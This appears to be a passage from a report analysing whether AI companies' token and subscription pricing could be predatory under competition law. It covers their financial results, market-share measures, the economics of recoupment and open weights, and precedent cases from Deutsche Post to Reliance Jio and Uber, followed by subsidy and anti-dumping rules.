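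The size of a loss depends on which line of the accounts a commentator quotes. For example, Tully and Rijo together give four results for Anthropic in the first half of 2026.

| Measure | Result, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Net result | Loss of $80.7 billion |
| Operating result | Loss of $0.69 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, without share-based pay and some other non-cash charges | Profit of $1.62 billion |
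| Free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) | Inflow of $3.45 billion |

Most of the net loss came from convertible notes, which are loans that will turn into shares. As Anthropic's valuation rose, the shares it owed became worth more. Accounting rules count this increase as a loss, although no cash leaves the company.

OpenAI's results for 2025 show a similar spread. The writer Ed Zitron made its audited statement public, and the Financial Times verified it. Cape Fear Advisors reports a net loss of $60.4 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion on revenue of $13.07 billion, while Axios put the cash OpenAI burned that year at $8 billion to $9 billion. None of these figures measures the loss on its tokens. But the operating loss was 1.6 times revenue, so customers' payments covered well under half of the company's operating costs, including research.

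Zhipu and the Shanghai developer MiniMax reported gross margins by product in the prospectuses for their Hong Kong listings. The figures are from 2025, before the shortages and the price cuts of 2026, but they show how far a company's average margin can be from the margins on its individual products.

| Company and period | Revenue | Loss for the period | Gross margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, first half of 2025 | 191 million yuan | 2.36 billion yuan | 59% on models installed on customers' own servers, −0.4% on cloud services |
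| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $53 million | $512 million | 69% on its API and business services, 5% on consumer apps |

MiniMax lost nearly ten times its revenue. Much of that loss was an accounting charge like Anthropic's, and excluding the charge and some other items, it lost $186 million. But its API and business customers paid more than three times the direct cost of serving them. Its consumer apps, which have many free users, barely covered their direct costs.

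Zhipu comes much closer to below-cost pricing. Its cloud services sold for slightly less than their direct costs, which are mostly computing, so the average price was close to average variable cost. Some customers may have paid well below that. If its costs and other prices had stayed at their early 2025 level, the 83% rise in its API prices in early 2026 would have lifted the cloud margin from about zero to 45%.

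None of these accounts gives the number of tokens sold. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that American oil and gas producers have to report their output, average sale price and average production cost. They want AI developers to do the same, using a common definition of a token. Company-wide averages would still mix small models with large ones and free users with paying ones. To test a suspect price for one model, an investigator would need that model's monthly volume, revenue and computing time.

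## Whether an AI company could raise prices after its rivals leave

A company that sells below cost can recover its losses from customers only if it can later charge them more without losing them. Market power is the ability to keep prices above the competitive level for some time. Most predation laws cover only companies that have a lot of market power or are close to getting it, because any other company that starts a price war will probably lose money while buyers benefit from the lower prices.

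Under European law, a low price can be predatory only if the company is already dominant when it charges it, while the American recoupment test concerns the market power the company would have afterwards. A small company with a rich backer might therefore recover all its losses without breaking European law.

### How the Commission decides who is dominant

The European Commission usually starts by defining the market. One common method is to ask whether a single company that sold every product in a group would gain from a small, lasting price rise, usually of 5 to 10%. Suppose every coding tool sells for $20 a month and costs $10 to supply. Raising the price to $22 increases the margin from $10 to $12, so the rise is profitable unless more than one customer in six leaves. If fewer would leave, coding tools are a market of their own, but if more would switch to general chatbots, the market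 includes chatbots too.

This method doesn't work for free chatbots, because a 10% increase on a price of zero is still zero. It also gives wrong results if the starting price is distorted. The Commission warns that an inflated price can make a market look too wide. A predatory price has the opposite effect. If one company charges $20 while its rivals need to charge $30 to survive, few customers will leave when it raises its price to $22, so the market will look narrower than it is.

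The Commission then looks at market shares. A share of 50% or more over a sustained period is normally enough to show dominance, and dominance is generally unlikely below 40%. The law firm Crowell's *European Commission Publishes Landmark Guidelines on Exclusionary Abuses by Dominant Companies* (2026) notes that the 2024 draft didn't contain the 40% threshold. A company below it can still be dominant, for example when customers depend on the company or its competitors are seriously short of capacity. The capacity exception could easily apply to AI. A developer with 35% of a market and plenty of chips faces little competitive pressure from rivals that are turning customers away, as Moonshot did in July 2026.

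Whether a company could raise prices also depends on entry barriers and switching costs. Entry barriers include large sunk costs, access to data and computing power, and network effects, which are harder for a newcomer to overcome when people use only one service. Large customers can offset a seller's power if they can switch quickly, sponsor a new supplier or make the product themselves. A company that is losing money can still be dominant.

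### Four possible markets

ChatGPT's share among consumer chatbots ranges from 38% to 81%, depending on the measure. The highest figure is Graphite's estimate, reported in EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026), and the lowest is from Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). Statcounter's *ChatGPT falls to all-time low* (2026), The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* and TechRadar's *The end of the AI honeymoon* give three other figures.

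| What the source counts | ChatGPT's share | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|
| Web and app sessions across six chatbots, September 2026 (EconoTimes) | Over 81% | Meta AI, Copilot and use of Gemini through Android's system features |
| Clicks from chatbots to other websites, April 2026 (Statcounter) | 76.85% | Every conversation that doesn't end in a click |
| Visits to chatbot websites, spring 2026 (The Decoder) | 53.7% | Mobile apps |
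| Users of AI assistants worldwide, May 2026 (TechRadar) | 46.4% | How much each person uses the assistant |
| Daily users of chatbot apps in the US, April 2026 (Apptopia) | 38.1% | Websites and other countries |

Under the European guidelines, OpenAI would look dominant on the first three measures if it kept those shares, might be dominant on the fourth, and probably wouldn't be on the last. None of them covers the European market, which is the one the Commission would need figures for. They also don't show how many tokens the models process. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that people can use far more tokens in the same number of sessions because some models write longer replies.

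The market for developer access to models consists of the tokens that businesses buy through an API. Menlo Ventures (2025) put Anthropic first in mid-2025 with 32% of enterprise use, followed by OpenAI with 25%, Google with 20% and DeepSeek with 1%. A later survey by a16z put OpenAI first with about 56% of spending. Menlo and a16z are venture capital firms, and each has invested in the company that came first in its own survey. Menlo surveyed only 150 technical decision-makers, according to TechBriefly (2025). Both surveys are too old to reflect the growth and price cuts of 2026.

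Token counts from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models, are more up to date. But they leave out everyone who buys directly from a developer or through a cloud company, and they don't reflect differences in price. If one company sells 80% of the tokens at $0.30 per million and its rival sells the other 20% at $10 per million, the first company has only 11% of the revenue.

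42neurons' *Enterprise LLM API market share by usage (leading providers)* puts Anthropic's share of enterprise coding at 54%, OpenAI's at about 21% and Google's at about 11%, using Menlo figures from late 2025. These figures measure model usage, so they don't show the market share of a company that builds its coding tool on another company's model.

Amazon received 26% of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, Microsoft 19% and Google 16% (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). No company is close to 40%, but these figures cover all cloud infrastructure, and shares of the chips that run AI models could be quite different.

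Market shares also change quickly. ChatGPT's share of chatbot website visits fell from 77.6% to 53.7% in a year. Claude's share of daily US app users rose from 1.3% in December 2025 to 16.6% in July 2026, then slipped to 14.4% in August, according to the September edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026). The Commission accepts that a high share can be short-lived in a fast-growing market with frequent new products, though a high share that stays stable may still show dominance.

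### Why recoupment would probably fail

An AI company that wanted to charge monopoly prices would have to outlast many competitors. If it had six serious rivals and each had an independent 80% chance of leaving, the chance that all six would leave would be about 26%. Google, Meta and Microsoft can fund AI with profits from their other businesses, so 80% is a high estimate.

Business customers can switch fairly easily. In a panel of about 1,000 companies cited by a16z, roughly 85% used OpenAI and 55% used Anthropic, so at least 40% must have used both. Even a company with a single supplier would accept only a limited price rise. For example, if a company spends $1 million a month, plans two years ahead and would have to pay $600,000 to test another model and adapt its software, it should switch over any lasting increase above $25,000 a month, or 2.5%.

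Consumers are less likely to have a second service ready. The July edition of Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that 86% of people used only one chatbot. In February, Fortune (2026) had used Apptopia's data to report that one in five used several. But Claude's rise shows that millions of people will try another chatbot within a few months.

Open weights limit later price rises, a constraint with no equivalent in airlines or ride-hailing. When a developer raises its prices, other companies can keep selling its existing open models. When DeepSeek raised its prices in August 2026, at least one outside host was already undercutting it on V4-Flash. If a predator bankrupted an open-weight rival, it would prevent that rival's next model, but hosts could keep selling the last one.

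### How it might succeed

AI models go out of date, so developers have to keep paying to train new ones. Suppose all but one developer have stopped training, and the survivor charges $5 per million tokens for a model that costs $1 per million to serve. It sells 500 trillion tokens a year and earns $2 billion before training costs. A newcomer could train an equally good model for $1 billion, but its arrival would push the price down to $2. The two companies would then split $500 million equally before training costs. The newcomer would lose $750 million in the year before its model went out of date, so it stays out even though the survivor's price is very profitable.

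Rivals could leave the market without anyone trying to force them out. John Dinsdale of Synergy Research Group, which produced the cloud figures, told Haranas that many of the newer cloud companies will struggle to make a profit and that the market will consolidate. He counts OpenAI and Anthropic among the newer companies. Under the long-purse theory, a richer company could drive them out just by scaring off their investors.

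Licences can weaken the check that open weights provide on prices. Under Moonshot's K2 licence, companies could sell the model freely, and only the largest had to display its name (Willison 2026). For Kimi K3, any company with more than $20 million in annual revenue needs a separate agreement before it can sell the model as a service. The technology blog Interconnected calls that threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform exceeds it. Moonshot has asked Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they earn from K3, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*. A host that needs $1 per million tokens to cover its own costs would have to charge $1.43 if it paid a 30% fee.

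K3 is also hard to host. ZURB's *Kimi K3 Broke the Rule That Open Meant Cheap* reports that the model doesn't fit on a standard server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Companies can still run it for their own use without paying Moonshot, but few will have the equipment.

A US government ban could remove this check on prices altogether. Under the older licences, an American host could download a Chinese model without dealing with its maker, and it is unclear whether the government could stop that. Interconnected points out that the government could much more easily block a contract with Moonshot. A ban would leave American closed models with fewer cheap competitors, whether or not any company had engaged in predatory pricing.

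Bundling is another possible barrier. In late 2025, twice as many US Android users reached Gemini through their phone's system features as through the Gemini app, according to Tech Digest. A rival has to persuade those people to install something else. But bundling hasn't always been enough to keep users. Microsoft's consumer Copilot app lost 84% of its daily US users between March and July 2026, despite the company's dominance on office computers.

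Memory and agents could make customers harder to win back. A chatbot that has two years of someone's conversations can give answers that a new one can't, and a company may have given its agents hundreds of instructions and permissions. If that raised the switching cost in the earlier example from $600,000 to $6 million, the customer would accept a lasting 25% price rise. There is little direct evidence of this yet. *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that 45% of new users of Claude's website were still using it after six months, up from 25%. They may have stayed because they felt locked in or because Claude had become more useful.

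### A developer that stops releasing weights

Suppose a developer publishes its models and sells tokens cheaply until its rivals close, then keeps its next model to itself. Its customers can still buy the last open model from other hosts, so

highest price ≈ hosts' price for the open model + extra value of the closed one

With hosts charging $1 per million tokens, the limit might change like this:

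| Age of the last open model | Extra value of the closed model | Highest price | Highest price if hosts owe the developer 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $0.30 | $1.30 | $1.73 |
| 1 year | $1.50 | $2.50 | $2.93 |
| 2 years | $4.00 | $5.00 | $5.43 |

If the competitive price for the closed model would have been $2, the developer can't charge even that much at first. With sales of 200 trillion tokens a year and no licence fee, it would be earning an extra $100 million a year by the end of the first year and $600 million a year by the end of the second. Open weights therefore only delay recoupment, though the delay gives a new rival time to train a competing model, if anyone will fund it.

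Some developers have already restricted access to their best models. Alibaba has tried offering its most advanced Qwen model only on its own cloud. MiniMax tightened its licence. According to BestHub, cloud companies had been undercutting developers by selling cheap coding plans based on the developers' open models. Alibaba and MiniMax still had plenty of rivals, so they were most likely trying to earn money from models that others were selling.

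Closing models too early can also hurt a developer. Moonshot's first model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to release its later ones openly. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, says open weights can spread a developer's influence even when it lacks the chips to serve everyone. A developer with plenty of chips and no rivals would have much less reason to release its weights.

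### A platform that pays for free AI

A platform with other sources of profit may never need to raise the price of its AI. For example, a platform might make $100 billion a year in profit from search advertising and lose $1 billion a year on a free assistant. If the assistant stops rivals from taking 2% of the advertising profit, it saves the platform $2 billion a year. This benefit starts immediately, so the recoupment inequality can hold even if the assistant always stays free. Users would instead be harmed by more advertising or slower improvement, which are harder to measure than a price increase.

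Google, which has search advertising, Android and a cloud business, is the closest real example, though none of the figures above shows that it runs Gemini at a loss. Its rivals have some of the same options. The Next Web's *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* reports that ChatGPT is also filling with ads, so OpenAI can earn money from users who don't pay.

European law can apply to predatory pricing in a market the company doesn't dominate, but only in specific circumstances. The European Commission looks for close links between that market and one the company does dominate, such as shared customers and competitors. It also considers whether the company's position in the dominated market gives it an advantage in the other. A company that dominated search might meet those conditions if it sold an assistant below cost to the same users. The law would be harder to apply to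 a cloud company that gave away tokens to sell storage, because even Amazon has only 26% of the worldwide cloud market.

### Below-cost entrants

A company that isn't dominant in any relevant market can sell below cost indefinitely without breaking the European rule on predation. DeepSeek had about 4% of chatbot website visits in spring 2026. Chinese open models together had only 1% of enterprise API use in late 2025, though *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) described growing interest by August. With shares this small, a Chinese developer could charge nothing in Europe while a government covered every loss, and the Commission would have no predation case. An American court could act against a company that wasn't yet a monopolist, but only if there was a dangerous probability that the company would become one. China's Pricing Law is unusual in covering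 companies of any size.

A low price is often the only way for a newcomer to win customers from an established company, which is a good reason not to restrict newcomers' pricing. Reliance Jio, for example, had no customers to exploit when it entered the Indian mobile market with free service. A rule strict enough to stop a state-backed entrant from selling below cost would also have stopped many ordinary start-ups.

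A state-backed entrant may be able to keep selling at a loss until it is dominant. European predation law would apply to its prices from then on, but its rivals might already have left. If it later raised its prices, the Commission could investigate them as excessive, which is a separate abuse under Article 102. If the state owner never wanted its money back, there would be no price rise to investigate.

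## How authorities have decided cases against technology and state-owned companies

Competition authorities rarely act against low prices. The European Commission's 2019 decision to fine the American chipmaker Qualcomm was its first predatory pricing decision since 2003, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *EU General Court Upholds Qualcomm's Strategic Predation as Abusive in Landmark Ruling*. No authority has yet published a decision finding that an AI service's price is predatory. The closest precedents involve parcels, broadband, phone chips, mobile service and taxis. In most of them, money from a monopoly, a parent company or outside investors helped cover the losses.

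### Deutsche Post

In the early 1990s the German state owned Deutsche Post, which had a legal monopoly on most letters and competed with private companies to deliver parcels for mail-order firms. United Parcel Service complained in 1994 that Deutsche Post was using profits from letters to keep parcel prices low. Deutsche Post also gave mail-order firms a special price only if they sent all or most of their parcels through it. According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 20 March 2001* (2001), it did this from 1974 to 2000.

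The two businesses shared sorting centres, vans and post offices, so the Commission had to decide which costs to assign to parcels. It counted only the extra costs of offering the parcel service, because Deutsche Post had to maintain a national network anyway. Suppose the network costs €1 billion a year and mail-order parcels add €200 million. Parcel income of €150 million would fail this test, but €250 million would pass, even if an accountant would also assign parcels €150 million of the network's cost. In a statement quoted in Post & Parcel's *EU fines Deutsche Post 24 mln eurs, orders parcel services split*, the Commission said that a monopolist's price in a competitive business "has to cover at least the additional or incremental cost".

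Deutsche Post's mail-order parcels failed this test from 1990 to 1995. The Commission relied on the shortfall itself and did not need a memo showing a plan to drive out rivals. It fined the company €24 million for the loyalty rebates but imposed no fine for the low prices, because the right way to measure such costs had not been clear at the time. Agence Europe's *Condemned for abuse of dominant position* (2001) reported that Deutsche Post also had to put its business parcel services into a separate company. The new company could still use the postal network, but it had to pay market prices, and rivals could use the network on the same terms.

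A state-owned telecoms company that adds an AI service to its existing data centres would benefit from the same test, since it would have to cover only the extra cost of that service, while a newcomer would have to pay for everything. The separation is a more useful precedent for AI. If a state-owned computing centre had to charge every developer the same market rent for its chips, it could no longer give one a hidden discount.

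### Wanadoo

Wanadoo Interactive sold broadband to French households. It was part of France Télécom, the former telephone monopoly, which was then 56% state-owned. The number of broadband subscribers in France grew from about 200,000 in January 2001 to more than a million less than two years later. Wanadoo charged 298 francs (about €45) a month for its main package, eXtense, and just over €20 for a cheaper service whose customers rented the broadband line separately.

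In *Commission Decision of 16 July 2003* (2003), the European Commission accepted that a company in a growing market can't be expected to recover the cost of winning customers immediately. It therefore spread Wanadoo's spending on advertising, special offers and sales commissions over 48 months, longer than Wanadoo's competitors did in their business plans. It also left out the cost of capital. Even so, Wanadoo didn't cover its variable costs until August 2001 or its full costs until October 2002. For eXtense, monthly income never covered the full cost of supplying the service during that period, so nothing was left to pay for winning customers, however long the Commission spread that cost.

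Wanadoo proposed testing instead whether each new group of subscribers would bring in more cash than it cost over its lifetime. The Commission objected that a successful predator would pass. If a company spends €100 to win a subscriber, loses €2 a month for a year and then earns €10 a month for three years, it makes a total profit of €236. But if it would have earned only €3 a month in those three years with rivals still in the market, it would have lost €16 on the same subscriber. A lifetime test for AI subscriptions would have the same weakness unless it used the margins expected if rivals stayed.

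The Commission also worked out when signing up new customers improves the business's cash position in the same month:

(existing customers + new customers) × monthly margin > new customers × cost of winning each one

A company might have 100,000 customers, earn a margin of €5 a month on each, and spend €100 to win each new one. If it adds 10,000 customers in a month, it fails this test because it earns €550,000 and spends €1 million on winning them. Yet each new customer pays back the €100 in 20 months. The eXtense package failed the test in every month from January 2001 to June 2002, but many healthy start-ups would fail it too, so the negative margin on supplying the service is much stronger evidence.

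For the period when Wanadoo covered its variable costs but not its full costs, the Commission needed evidence of a plan, which it found in the company's own papers. The later court judgment, published by BAILII, quotes a planning letter for 2001 that called "our pre-emption of the ADSL market" imperative and aimed for 70 to 80% of that market. (ADSL is broadband over a telephone line.) A strategy note from December 2001 put a dominant market share first, with "the period of profitability only coming later".

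Wanadoo replied that these were informal remarks taken out of context. An ambitious start-up might well write the same things to its investors. But the papers were more damaging because other evidence showed Wanadoo knew its rivals couldn't match its prices without losing money. In June 2001, France Télécom had sent it a statement from the head of AOL France, who said that AOL was technically ready but had stayed out of French broadband because it would lose money. A similar message in the files of a dominant AI company could matter more than boasts about market share.

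Wanadoo also argued that higher volumes would lower its costs. The European Commission answered that denying rivals the same savings could be one of the aims of predation. Until October 2002, Wanadoo's parent, France Télécom, charged internet providers less per unit of traffic as their volume grew. A provider needed about 16,000 subscribers in the Paris region and 81,000 elsewhere to get the lowest rates. Wanadoo passed both thresholds in April 2001, but none of its ADSL rivals had done so by August 2002. Because Wanadoo's savings came partly from its parent's price list, they were weaker evidence of real efficiency than the savings an AI developer makes by learning to run its chips better.

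Wanadoo took 80 to 90% of the growth in French broadband during 2001. Mangoosta, a new competitor that never had more than about 5,000 ADSL subscribers, raised its monthly price by 18% to limit its losses and went into administration that August. Wanadoo blamed the failure on Mangoosta's risky strategy. The Commission considered it a typical case of low prices driving out a new entrant, though it didn't need to prove this to find an abuse.

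The Commission fined Wanadoo €10.35 million, about 2.6% of its turnover in 2001. The Court of First Instance rejected the first appeal, holding that rapid market growth was no reason to suspend the competition rules (*Court upholds Commission decision*, 2007). In *France Télécom SA v Commission of the European Communities* (2009), the European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, dismissed the final appeal and confirmed that the Commission didn't have to prove recoupment. The court reasoned that even if a dominant company never recovers its losses, it can strengthen its position when rivals leave, and customers then have less choice.

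The Commission had examined recoupment anyway. It thought Wanadoo was unlikely to raise its subscription price and would instead recover its losses as its costs fell. An AI company could do the same, and an investigator watching for a price rise would miss it. If a million tokens cost $2.50 to supply and sell for $2, the seller loses 50 cents. A year later the cost might be $1. If competition would by then have pushed the price down to $1.20, a seller that still charges $2 earns 80 cents more than it would have if its rivals had stayed in the market.

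The abuse ended in October 2002, when France Télécom cut the fees it charged internet providers to carry their traffic by an average of 45%. Wanadoo could then cover its costs without raising its prices, and so could its rivals. A cloud company that also sells its own AI models is in a similar position to France Télécom. If it charges all developers high rents for chips while selling its own models cheaply, lowering those rents for everyone might restore competition while keeping prices low for customers.

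### Qualcomm

Qualcomm sold chips that connect phones and other devices to 3G mobile networks. Between mid-2009 and mid-2011, it sold some of them below cost to two important customers, the Chinese manufacturers Huawei and ZTE. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Abuse of a dominant position* (2024), the European Commission found that Qualcomm meant to eliminate its main competitor at the time, the British company Icera.

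The Commission first had to work out what Huawei and ZTE had paid Qualcomm after rebates and other payments. The General Court of the European Union's judgment in *Qualcomm, Inc. v European Commission* (2024) puts this reconstruction of prices and the choice of a cost measure under separate headings. The Commission then compared the prices with long-run average incremental cost (LRAIC). Qualcomm objected to the cost benchmarks, but the court found that they favoured the company. A price below LRAIC is also below average total cost (ATC).

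To prove intent, the Commission used internal Qualcomm documents about the threat from Icera and indirect evidence, such as which customers received the discounts. Huawei and ZTE were the customers Icera most needed in order to grow. By discounting only to them, Qualcomm could do the most damage to Icera while keeping its prices up for other customers.

The Commission fined Qualcomm €242.0 million. In September 2024 the General Court cut the fine to €238.7 million, accepting part of one argument about how the Commission had calculated it and rejecting all of Qualcomm's other arguments. Clifford Chance's *Qualcomm Case* (2024) noted that the company could still appeal to the Court of Justice. Such an appeal can concern only points of law.

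Large AI customers also negotiate private discounts, so an investigator would need to reconstruct the real prices in the same way. Suppose a company buys 10 trillion tokens a year at a list price of $3 per million, for a total of $30 million, and the seller gives it $18 million in cloud credits in return. If the credits are worth their face value, the real price is $1.20 per million tokens. That is below the illustrative serving cost of $1.39 used earlier, even though the list price is more than twice that cost. If the seller offered such credits only to a rival's two largest customers, the case would closely resemble Qualcomm's.

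The timing was much less encouraging for victims of predation. Icera complained in June 2009, and Nvidia bought it in May 2011 and closed its modem business in 2015. The Commission decided the case in 2019, ten years after the complaint, and the General Court ruled five years after that. Developers might easily release ten generations of AI models before a comparable case ended.

### Reliance Jio

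Reliance Jio entered the Indian mobile market on 5 September 2016 with free calls and data, and kept most of its service free until the end of March 2017. Reliance Industries, a conglomerate with large oil and petrochemical profits, paid for the network. Bharti Airtel, then the market leader, complained to the Competition Commission of India (CCI) that the free service was predatory pricing.

The CCI dismissed the complaint against Jio on 9 June 2017 without comparing the price with any measure of cost. Mandhani (2017), in *Reliance Jio's Free Services Not Anti-Competitive*, quotes the CCI's reasoning that free services raise competition concerns only when a dominant company offers them with an anti-competitive aim. Jio had about 6% of India's mobile subscribers at the end of 2016, so the CCI did not need to consider whether its aim was anti-competitive.

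That share depended on how the CCI defined the market. According to MediaNama (2017), the CCI put all wireless telecoms services in one market. Jio offered only the newer 4G service, and its share would have been much larger if the CCI had counted only 4G users. Airtel argued instead that Jio's power came from its radio spectrum. According to Bar and Bench, Airtel claimed that Jio held 50% of one frequency band and 56% of another, the latter shared with a different operator. In AI, the equivalent argument would be that a company with few customers is already dominant because it controls most of the available chips.

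Airtel also accused Reliance Industries of using its strength in other markets to enter telecoms. According to The Quint, the CCI answered that a huge investment is not in itself leverage of a dominant position, particularly when the investor isn't in the business concerned. If the CCI applied the same reasoning to a sovereign wealth fund, the fund could finance years of free AI in India without breaking the rule against leveraging dominance, as long as the AI company itself wasn't dominant.

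The average price of a gigabyte of mobile data in India fell from more than 200 rupees in 2015 to about 12 in 2018. Several operators then left the market. Aircel and Reliance Communications became insolvent, Vodafone and Idea merged, and Airtel took over the consumer mobile businesses of Tata and Telenor. Jio became the largest operator within about three years of its launch. Jio and its main rivals raised their prices in 2019, 2021 and 2024.

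This looks like predation followed by recoupment, but the evidence is mixed. India had too many operators before Jio arrived, many of them heavily indebted. A 2019 Supreme Court ruling also left the older companies with very large bills for licence fees. Data remained far cheaper than in 2015 even after the later price rises, so most users probably gained. Bhatia and Palepu argued early on, in *Reliance Jio*, that Jio's pricing might not count as predatory even though its behaviour was.

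The Indian government helped keep a third private operator, Vodafone Idea, in business by converting money the company owed it into shares. By 2025 the government held about 49% of the company. This state backing came after the price war and preserved competition. A government could do the same for an AI developer that a richer rival was about to drive out of the market.

### Uber

In 2015 the Indian taxi company Meru complained to the Competition Commission of India (CCI) that Uber was using investors' money to charge passengers less than it paid drivers in the Delhi area. The CCI refused to investigate, but an appeal tribunal ordered it to, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in September 2019. Meru had alleged that Uber lost 204 rupees, about $3, on each trip, and the judges thought such a loss made little economic sense except as an attempt to eliminate competitors.

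India's Supreme Court was deciding only whether to allow an investigation when it inferred from Uber's losses on each trip that the company intended to eliminate competitors. That inference was weak, because a start-up can also lose money on each sale in order to build a network. The investigation found that Uber wasn't dominant in Delhi, where it faced strong competition from the Indian company Ola. Losses on every trip could not make up for the lack of dominance, and the Competition Commission of India closed the case in 2021.

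In the United States, the owners of Sidecar, a ride-hailing company that had closed in 2015, sued Uber in 2018. They said Uber's subsidised fares and driver payments had forced Sidecar out of the market. A federal judge in San Francisco dismissed their first complaint in January 2020 and let an amended version go ahead that May. The court never ruled on whether Uber's fares were predatory.

One difficulty was that Lyft was still competing with Uber. Suppose Uber spends $1 billion to drive out Sidecar, and fares later rise enough to bring the surviving companies $1.2 billion in extra profit. If Lyft gets 30% of that profit, Uber gets only $840 million and loses $160 million overall. The same problem would arise if OpenAI drove out one competitor and left Google and Anthropic to share the benefit.

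Both Uber cases also show that investor funding is not enough to prove predatory pricing. It can explain how a company survives its losses, but a complainant in India must still prove that the company is dominant, and one in the United States must prove that the company has a realistic prospect of recouping those losses.

### Red envelopes in China

Chinese technology companies gave away large sums to attract users to their AI apps before the Lunar New Year of 2026. Caixin Global's *China's Tech Giants Wage Lunar New Year Subsidy War* (2026) lists campaigns worth 500 million yuan at Baidu and 1 billion yuan at Tencent. Alibaba set aside 3 billion yuan, or about $430 million. Michigan Public (2026) reports that free tea was meant to get people used to asking a chatbot to buy things for them. It also cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that the top apps spent more than $1.1 billion in total.

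On 13 February, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) summoned Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance's Douyin, JD.com, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale. It told them to follow the laws on pricing, unfair competition, consumer rights and e-commerce, and to avoid cutthroat competition in their promotions, according to Cheng (2026).

It is less clear whether AI was the reason for the meeting. The law firm CMS's *China regulatory update* says only that the meeting "may have been related" to the AI giveaways. Four of the seven companies or their parents were competing for AI users. But JD.com, Meituan and Taobao Flash Sale were also competing over food and other fast deliveries, so the meeting could have concerned both AI and deliveries. Caixin Global's *Beijing Pressures Internet Platforms to Rein in Cutthroat Competition* (2026) lists earlier talks in 2025 about subsidies in the delivery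 business.

SAMR announced no cost test and no finding against the AI promotions, so the summons was a warning about them and set no precedent on AI prices. Three days after the meeting, Table.Media's *Subsidy battle* (2026) described Beijing as letting the giveaways continue for now.

If a cost test used the method from the Wanadoo case, its result would depend on how long users stay. Alibaba's Qwen app had just over 100 million monthly users, according to Asia Society, so its campaign cost about 30 yuan per user. Spread over 48 months, that is about 0.6 yuan a month, which a little advertising or a small commission on purchases could cover. If the typical user left after three months, the cost would be 10 yuan a month. Chatbot users can switch much more easily than broadband customers, so an investigator would need Alibaba's own figures on how long Qwen users stay.

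### Free subscriptions in India

AI companies have used free subscriptions to win users in India. In 2025 Airtel gave its customers a year of Perplexity's paid search service, Jio offered eligible customers 18 months of Google's paid Gemini plan, and OpenAI made its ChatGPT Go plan free for a year. The Competition Commission of India has published no ruling against any of these offers.

Perplexity could rely on the Jio decision, because it had a small share of any plausible market. OpenAI's position would depend on how the CCI defined the market, since ChatGPT leads among consumer chatbots on most measures. Google is more exposed, because the CCI fined it in 2022 for abusing its dominance in markets connected with Android phones, and Indian law bars companies from using dominance in one market to enter or protect another. Google also runs the AI service itself, so the CCI's argument that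 Reliance Industries was only an investor wouldn't apply. A complainant would still have to show that Google had used its position in Android to promote the free plan, which would be harder for an offer that came through Jio.

### What decided the cases

| Case | Who could cover the losses | What decided it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deutsche Post | Its letter monopoly | Parcel income below incremental cost | Separate company, no fine for the low prices |
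| Wanadoo | France Télécom and its group | Prices below cost, and for part of the period a plan | €10.35 million fine |
| Qualcomm | Its profits on other sales | Prices below cost to two customers, and intent to eliminate Icera | €238.7 million fine |
| Reliance Jio | Its parent company | No dominance | Complaint dismissed |
| Uber in Delhi | Outside investors | No dominance | Case closed |
| Uber and Sidecar | Outside investors | Never decided | No ruling on the fares |

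State ownership didn't change the cost test in either European case that involved it. The Commission compared Deutsche Post's and Wanadoo's prices with their costs, as it later did with Qualcomm's. Money from Wanadoo's corporate group mattered more when the Commission assessed whether Wanadoo was dominant. Wanadoo's parent published telephone directories, which earned an operating profit of €218 million in 2001, while its internet businesses lost €359 million. The Commission counted this financial support, along with France Télécom's 700 shops and technical help, among the sources of Wanadoo's market power.

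In a footnote on recoupment citing Sappington and Sidak, the Commission also observed that a public enterprise has less need to recover its losses because the state ultimately guarantees its survival. That would be a useful argument against a state-owned AI company that claimed its low prices couldn't be predatory because it could never recoup its losses. However, neither the Commission nor the Court of Justice relied on it to decide the case.

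These few cases can't show that authorities are harsher on state-owned companies. Deutsche Post and France Télécom had both inherited national networks from a legal monopoly, which made dominance easier to prove. A state-backed Chinese developer entering Europe has no such network, so its position would be much closer to Jio's.

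## Rules against subsidies and dumping

A price that depends on state money can pass every cost test in competition law. Suppose a developer rents chips from a state-owned computing centre for 7 yuan an hour instead of the full cost of 10, so that it pays 0.7 yuan per million tokens instead of 1. If it charges 0.8 yuan per million tokens, it covers its own costs and gives up no profit, but a rival that pays the full rent would lose money by matching that price.

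The OECD's *Competition Law and State-Owned Enterprises* (2018) treats such a company as competing on its merits, even though a government created those merits artificially. It argues against a finding of predation because the government's decision, not the company's, causes the distortion. The exception is a business that is part of a ministry and in effect awards itself the cheap inputs. In that case, an authority could compare the business's price with the full cost of 1 yuan.

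Under subsidy rules, investigators have to establish who paid the 0.3 yuan shortfall and whether that payment harmed other producers. The developer's reasons for charging 0.8 yuan hardly matter.

### Duties on goods

An anti-dumping duty is an extra tax on imports that a foreign company sells below their normal value. The importing country must show that the export price is below that value, that its own industry has suffered or faces material injury, and that the dumped imports are the cause. The server maker described at the start charges $30,000 at home and $25,000 abroad, so the duty could be as high as $5,000 per machine. The duty can apply even though the exports are profitable, since each server costs only $20,000 to make, and even though no government gave the company any money.

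A countervailing duty offsets a subsidy. To impose one, the importing country has to show that a government or public body made a financial contribution, that the company benefited, and that the support was specific, meaning limited to certain companies or industries. It also has to show injury. If the server maker received $3,000 of specific subsidy per machine, the duty could not exceed $3,000 per machine.

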